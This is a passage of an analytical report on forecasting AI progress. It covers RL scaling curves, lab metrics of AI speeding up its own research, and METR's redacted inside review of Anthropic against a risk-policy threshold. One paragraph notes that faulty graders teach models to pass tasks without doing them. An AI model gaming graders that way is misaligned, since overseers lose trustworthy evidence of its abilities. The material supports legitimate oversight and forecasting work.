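where R(C) is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

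To test the method, the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run and predicted the rest. Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the second half closely followed the prediction from the first 50,000.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, a fix MiniMax had published, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, but slowed early progress. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so an outsider can't assume that the method that leads at small scale will stay ahead.

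The curve is of limited use for forecasting because the researchers fitted it to results on held-out problems from the same collection of mathematics questions as the training problems, so it predicts improvement on problems of the same kind. The runs were also small. At 10% utilisation, the largest performed about 9 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI would have used on RL for GPT-5 under the 45% assumption used earlier.

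A lab's straight-line chart can't show where the ceiling is. In this invented example, the straight line passes through the first two points of an S-curve with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 53% |
| 32,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 67% |

The straight line and the S-curve are only a point apart after one more doubling, a gap that normal noise would hide. After three more doublings, the straight line is well above the S-curve's ceiling.

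*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real training runs. The researchers fitted the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, and both matched almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

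### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that the gains from RL would soon become too expensive. In the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which lets the finished model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute to produce the same gain, so 10,000 times the RL compute is worth 100 times the inference compute. The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this, since the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

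Each GPT generation used 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Earlier research suggests that getting the same improvement from inference takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so Ord concludes that it would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because labs started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to this point, and that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would end cheap RL scaling.

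The millionfold figure is sensitive to error because its exponent is a product of rough estimates. If RL compute had to grow by 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference compute, instead of twice as many, a GPT-sized step would take about 32,000 times as much RL compute. The slopes also come mainly from one company's results on one mathematics contest.

A month before Ord's essay, Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's figures, tripling RL compute is worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. Part of the disagreement is over whether the gains from longer reasoning count as gains from RL. RL teaches a model to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples. Ord credits most of the resulting gain to inference, but without RL the model could not have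 used the extra time.

Ord's calculation also keeps the training method and the underlying model fixed. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the method, and a larger model using a sixth of the RL compute beat their 8-billion-parameter one. Labs can therefore make RL more productive by pre-training better models. Ord wrote that pre-training had stalled, but OpenAI's loss curve and the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run suggest it has since resumed.

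Ord is probably right that labs can't repeat the early growth in RL, which cost them almost nothing, but his case that little progress can follow is much weaker. If more of the progress does come from longer reasoning, that affects the speed of takeoff, because reasoning uses compute every time a model runs. An AI researcher that thinks 30 times longer needs about 30 times the compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them.

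### Making enough good environments

Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and suggests that growth was not faster partly because RL environments take time to build.

Several 2026 projects used AI to build environments cheaply. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that generating one takes about three minutes and 223,000 tokens, with a success rate of 93%. At that pace, generating 1,827 environments, as DeepSeek did, would take about 100 hours. But the project used its environments to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, and many of them would probably be too easy for a frontier model to learn from.

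Artificial environments also make training cheaper. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) trains models to operate apps through the screen, using generated copies in place of real apps. Twelve attempts in each of 1,000 real apps would cost more than $28,000 in device rental and AI grading, or over $2 an attempt. The copies run locally and simple programs grade the attempts, so the cost is negligible. About 27% of the copies work on the first try, and 82% work within five.

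A cheap environment can still do harm if its grader is wrong, because a model that passes without doing the task learns to do so again. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares models trained on raw AI-generated websites with models trained on versions that had been checked and repaired. The models trained on the checked versions did better outside the synthetic sites. The experiment was small, with each training run taking about three hours on a single GPU, but it supports counting only checked environments as useful supply.

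Environments for long tasks matter most for automating research, and they are the hardest to make. The tasks are difficult to grade, and each attempt takes a long time. If an attempt takes ten hours and the model must finish each round before learning from it, 200 rounds take 83 days. Labs reduce the wait by updating the model while older attempts are still running. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they allowed up to eight updates during an attempt, which would cut the 83 days to about ten at best. If each attempt took a week, 200 rounds would still take almost six months. AI could ease the shortage of environments by building and checking them itself, which would be one way for it to speed up AI research.

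### Whether the skill carries over

If RL improved models only at the kinds of task they are trained on, labs would have to build environments for every part of AI research. DeepSeek argues that gains from RL carry over to other tasks, because V3.2 did well on tool-use benchmarks whose tools and environments were not part of its RL training. Meta's held-out results also suggest this, although held-out tasks can closely resemble training tasks.

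Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not help on every task.

The same experiments tested whether RL teaches new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. On most tasks, especially in mathematics, RL made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle, however, both of Qwen's success rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

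To find out why, the researchers compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original might have used it in a larger sample. In the researchers' mathematical model, RL could produce all these results just by changing how often a language model chooses strategies it already has. Its gains carry over to new tasks that suit the favoured strategies, but it gets worse at tasks that need a strategy it now uses less often.

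Frontier models train on far more varied tasks than these small models and may generalise better. But the results are a reason not to assume that more RL on coding will produce research taste, for which nobody has a quick and reliable grader.

### When RL catches up with pre-training

RL can grow much faster than total compute only while it is a small part of the total. Suppose that it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold a year, while pre-training grows fourfold. RL draws level when

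0.1 × 10^t = 4^t

which gives t = ln(10) / ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years.

| Years | Pre-training | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The total in this example grows more than fivefold in the second year. If the lab can increase its total training compute only fourfold a year, it has to move compute from pre-training to RL. RL would then use as much compute as pre-training after 1.9 years and the whole budget after 2.6. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

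The catch-up could also be much shorter. If RL grew tenfold every four months, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training to parity in ten months, and from a tenth in five. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth could not last much more than a year.

How sharply progress slows afterwards depends on how fast RL compute was growing and how useful RL is. The table measures progress in GPT-sized steps, each equal to the gain from using 100 times as much pre-training compute. It assumes that gains from RL and pre-training can be added together, that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year throughout, and that RL compute grows at the same rate once it has caught up. It leaves out gains from better algorithms and longer reasoning.

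| Growth of RL before it catches up | Value of a tenfold increase in RL | Steps a year before | Steps a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | Ord's estimate | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold a year | same as pre-training | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tenfold every four months | Ord's estimate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold every four months | same as pre-training | 1.80 | 0.60 |

Progress slows by about 15% in the first case and by two thirds in the last. An outsider who saw 0.80 steps a year could not tell from the scores alone whether the pace would fall to 0.60 or 0.40. The faster pace on the ECI since 2024 could also include a temporary boost from RL, in which case a forecaster who extends that trend for several years assumes that something else will replace the boost.

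It is unclear how much of the boost remains. If xAI's chart and Ord's guess were right, the leading closed labs had little catching up left to do by early 2026. But METR's November results still showed rapid growth. Larger pre-training runs, better environments or better methods may have replaced the boost, or the other labs may have been further from parity than Ord thought. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 suggests that some open-weight developers could still make gains with little extra compute at the end of 2025, which could help them narrow the gap.

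Closed labs don't publish how they split compute between RL and pre-training, so outsiders can't tell when RL will finish catching up. They also can't easily separate the effects of this catch-up from those of AI speeding up research, so RL is a rival explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic.

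## What the labs report about AI speeding up their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some direct evidence of how much AI helps with their research. They count the code that AI writes, ask employees how much faster they work, rate how much of the work AI leads, and check how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. A takeoff forecast requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up research progress. None of these figures measures that, and it is difficult to derive from them.

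### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. By September 2026 it was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026).

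The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster programmers work. A programmer who describes a function to Claude and checks the result, instead of typing it, has gone from 0% to 100% AI-written code but may have saved only part of the time. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

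Outsiders can learn more from the amount of code per engineer. At Anthropic, it was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

### From more code to more research

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while the other half of the work takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50/10 + 50 = 55 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of two.

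This limit is called Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. If reviewing the extra code added ten hours to the project in the example, the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5.

In this example, the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects and so writes only 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Either they had found good uses for far more code per project, or much of the new code was worth little.

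Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as good as the old and researchers divided their time sensibly. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.) In the simplest version,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

where the exponents are the shares of time that researchers spent on each before AI. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

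The result could depend on how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking or interpreting results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as in the 100-hour project. When σ is high, more of one can largely make up for less of the other. The table applies Kwa's model to three values of σ, assuming an eightfold rise in code output.

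| σ | Coding uplift required | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Output hardly changes across the table. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous coding uplift could have produced eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller uplift would be enough. At σ = 0, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

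The weak point is the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to 2.1-fold. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a 1.6-fold gain in research output.

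Kwa's own central estimate is a labour uplift of 2.5. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic reported in its filing that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's model takes the square root of that multiple, which gives a labour uplift of about 6.7, enough to more than double the pace of progress. But the multiple had been eight a quarter earlier. It seems more likely that agents had begun to add large amounts of code with little human attention than that labour uplift had risen so quickly. If so, lines of code are no longer a usable input to Kwa's model.

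### What employees believe

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI speeds up their work. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of about twofold and a mean of over threefold. A March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams about Mythos Preview produced the fourfold figure that Redwood Research questioned.

Anthropic has since clarified that it asked people how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude the extra tasks people take on only because AI makes them easy, which answers part of Redwood's complaint. It is still unclear whether people counted meetings or time spent waiting for experiments. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than four.

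People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. It actually made them about 20% slower.

Most of these developers had little practice with the tools, and AI has improved greatly since. The slowdown therefore probably doesn't apply to Anthropic, but the error in the developers' judgement may well apply. Such trials are also getting harder to run. When METR tried a follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so the tasks they submitted were not typical of their work.

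Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a staff survey as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

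METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In an OpenAI survey reported in November 2026, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. The survey's question is better because it makes people weigh AI against resources whose value they know, though the choice is hypothetical.

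The answers can be converted into rough uplifts. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, AI makes each person worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7 people. The labour uplift is lower than that, because extra people are less useful than the same people working faster. Redwood's exponents imply that losing 30% of computing power cuts the pace of algorithmic progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of what it was. A labour uplift of 1.34 would make up for the loss.

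Uplifts between 1.3 and 1.7 would make overall progress only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Todd similarly judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. The index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

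By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and that none was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned it a level.

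The jump from under 1% to 26% may overstate the change, because the index counts only tasks that pass a threshold. In an invented example, Anthropic counts a task as led by AI when AI does more than 75% of the effort. AI's share rises from 70% in February to 80% in August on a quarter of tasks, and stays at 50% on the rest. The index rises from zero to 25%, but human effort falls only from 45% to 42.5% of the total, so staff can do about 6% more work. The index could also miss progress on tasks that stay below the threshold.

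The 26% figure also does not translate directly into an uplift. If it were a share of working time and supervision took no time, handing that work to Claude would let staff do 1/0.74, or 1.35 times as much. Supervision does take time, which makes the gain smaller, while Claude's help with the other 74% makes it larger. A forecaster who extends the index to a date when AI leads all of the work would also have to assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones AI already leads.

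### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. It published its first account, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, uses a revised method. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

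| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which alone could produce a large rise in success rates. Suppose researchers give agents only these two kinds of work. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 57% even if the agents don't improve. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

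Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the success rates. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. But Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising, even though code per contributor had grown about eightfold. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence that AI is not close to doubling the pace of research.

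The plateau is consistent with a bottleneck in computing power, since every experiment needs chips however quickly someone writes the code. Research could still be accelerating if researchers are running better or larger experiments, but the gain would then have to come from choosing experiments well, and the labs have much less evidence that AI is good at this.

Anthropic tests Claude on the well-defined research task of making the code that trains a small model run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

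To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments in work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step. A Claude model that was given the session's outcome rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, doing better in this test is much easier than having better judgement than researchers in general. As of August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents at OpenAI produced.

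### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Naam tested forecasts based on time horizons against OpenAI's data and similar data that Google published for Gemini 4. He used METR's trend to convert models' ECI scores into projected horizons, then compared these with the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside each company. The projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model from any company on 1 September, he projected a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

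A rough check is to fit METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% is close to Naam's, although it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Naam also argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend, but that comparison depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The fitted horizon would take about 19 months to double at 80%, whereas at 50% it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's four.

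The two kinds of horizon are not directly comparable. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates human effort on its own projects, presumably for someone who knows them. If a newcomer needs four times as long, that accounts for a fourfold difference between the horizons. OpenAI also counts a task as a failure if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent then finished it. According to the September account, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one intervention.

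The best reply to Naam, which he also discusses, is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's typical slope, that makes the agent's 80% horizon look about five times shorter than it is. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

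Together, these factors of four and five would explain a twentyfold gap, which is most of Naam's 33-fold gap. Both factors are guesses, and another bias works in Naam's favour, because researchers probably give agents the tasks that suit them. The agents' success rate across all of a lab's work would therefore be lower than OpenAI's figures.

If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay a given horizon on real work by 20 months, but a 1.7-fold gap would delay it by only three. Naam is right that forecasters can't read an agent's performance inside a lab directly off METR's chart, but his data don't yet show that the trend itself is wrong.

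### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The labs have reasons to make AI's contribution look large. They sell the coding agents whose success they report, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of its code. High figures also support their policy proposals. Anthropic published its code statistics together with a call for a way to pause AI development that other countries and labs could verify. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September figures appeared at the same time as its chief scientist called for the industry to slow down.

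The labs also have reasons to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold for dramatic acceleration, so a lower estimate makes it easier to argue that a model is safe to release. A lab that disclosed a strong feedback loop might invite regulation or encourage rivals to copy its methods. The February survey supported Anthropic's claim of low risk, and it contained an error that favored that claim.

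These incentives conflict, so outsiders can't correct the figures just by lowering them. The raw counts are probably accurate, especially those in a securities filing, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. Labs have more freedom to choose what to measure and when to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Naam complains that Anthropic publishes less detail than OpenAI, even though Anthropic says that AI may soon double the company's pace of progress.

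OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

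## What reviewers with inside access found at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. METR published its assessment on 5 November. It is the most detailed inside evidence forecasters have, and they can use it to check what outsiders inferred from public data.

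### How METR carried out the review

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its review of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

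METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to list its shares, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

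### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which Epoch AI designed. The online reference page *Epoch AI* says AECI covers around 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Because few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, AECI and ECI scores are not strictly comparable, although they are close for many models.

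METR compared the pace of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its earlier pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years of progress in one. But Brinsa points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty.

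The assumption about difficulty matters because the index has no natural unit. A ten-point gain near the top of the scale equals one lower down only if the statistical model spaces the difficulties correctly. The estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.1 if each point gained since October 2025 counted for 58% as much as the main analysis assumes, and rise to 2.9 if each counted for about one and a half times as much. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

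The figure of 1.4 suggests that Anthropic may have started from a slow baseline. If the recent pace is about 29 points a year in both comparisons, then 1.9 implies an earlier pace of 15 points a year for Anthropic, and 1.4 implies about 21 for the whole industry. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was.

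Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence METR could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link to messier real work is uncertain.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

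METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.24 times as fast. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view.

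The interviews show how AI could speed up research without doing all of it alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

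In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 12-fold labour uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. Making progress 1.8 times as fast would take only about a 4.2-fold uplift.

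Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds the poll more plausible. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She calculates that AI would initially have to speed up labour by a factor of four to nine to double the overall pace of progress. Sustaining that pace requires a growing speedup, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that a factor of around 10 is needed today.

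That is hard to reconcile with Thomas Kwa's July note for METR, which used Anthropic's second-quarter code output to estimate a labour uplift of 2.5. For both estimates to be right, labour uplift would have had to quadruple in a few months. It could have risen quickly as Anthropic's internal models improved, but it is at least as likely that one of the estimates is badly wrong or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

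### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these cuts. According to Bot Mutiny, its table of redactions lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make the report harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

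Readers can dispute the AECI scores, but they can't check METR's statements that AI caused most of the current acceleration or that training compute did not grow faster. They also can't check METR's finding, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters need that finding most because it concerns the future, which the AECI chart does not cover.

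Even a reader who trusts METR completely should be unsure of its conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives it some reason to soften its criticism, although it did criticise these redactions.

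### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also showed how much a lab's wording can conceal. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July 2026, which rated the risk from automated research and development as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, observes that Anthropic was less confident in this view than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

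The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

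The public statement accurately described 1.97, but an outsider could just as reasonably have read it as meaning 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the uncertainty is anything like METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless.

It mattered to Anthropic because a doubling is part of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk from stronger models. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

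- overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic expects it to be; and
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its share prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as saying that Anthropic had already met it.

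The choice of baseline could change that answer. METR's factor of two is measured against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that period, it would need 36 to meet the threshold, and 29 would fall well short.

### What the unreleased models add to the chart

METR's AECI chart includes unreleased models, each dated to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz thinks the chart doesn't fit the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace, though he argues that one could still defend that view if the unreleased models were left out. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in Anthropic's document for an earlier Haiku model to 1.9 in METR's report.

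The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tested this in *dprkay's Shortform* by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with only public models, with only Opus models, and with several other trend lines. In one version, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fitted quite well. In another, the faster growth began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, and was 1.69 times the old pace.

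The difference matters for a forecast. The table is based on an assumed old pace of about 15 points a year and a jump of 5.4 points five months into the first year. The size of the jump is roughly how far Mythos Preview stood above the old trend on Anthropic's April chart.

| Explanation | Points gained in the year to October 2026 | Points gained in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 15 |
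| Jump only | 21 | 15 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 26 | 25 |
| Steady 1.9 times the old pace | 29 | 29 |

The unreleased models help rule out the second row, since later models kept scoring above it. They help much less in choosing between the last two rows, because those are only three points apart after a year and the error in a single model's score can be larger than that. A forecaster who projects the steady line expects 16% more progress over the following year than one who projects the jump and the smaller change of pace.

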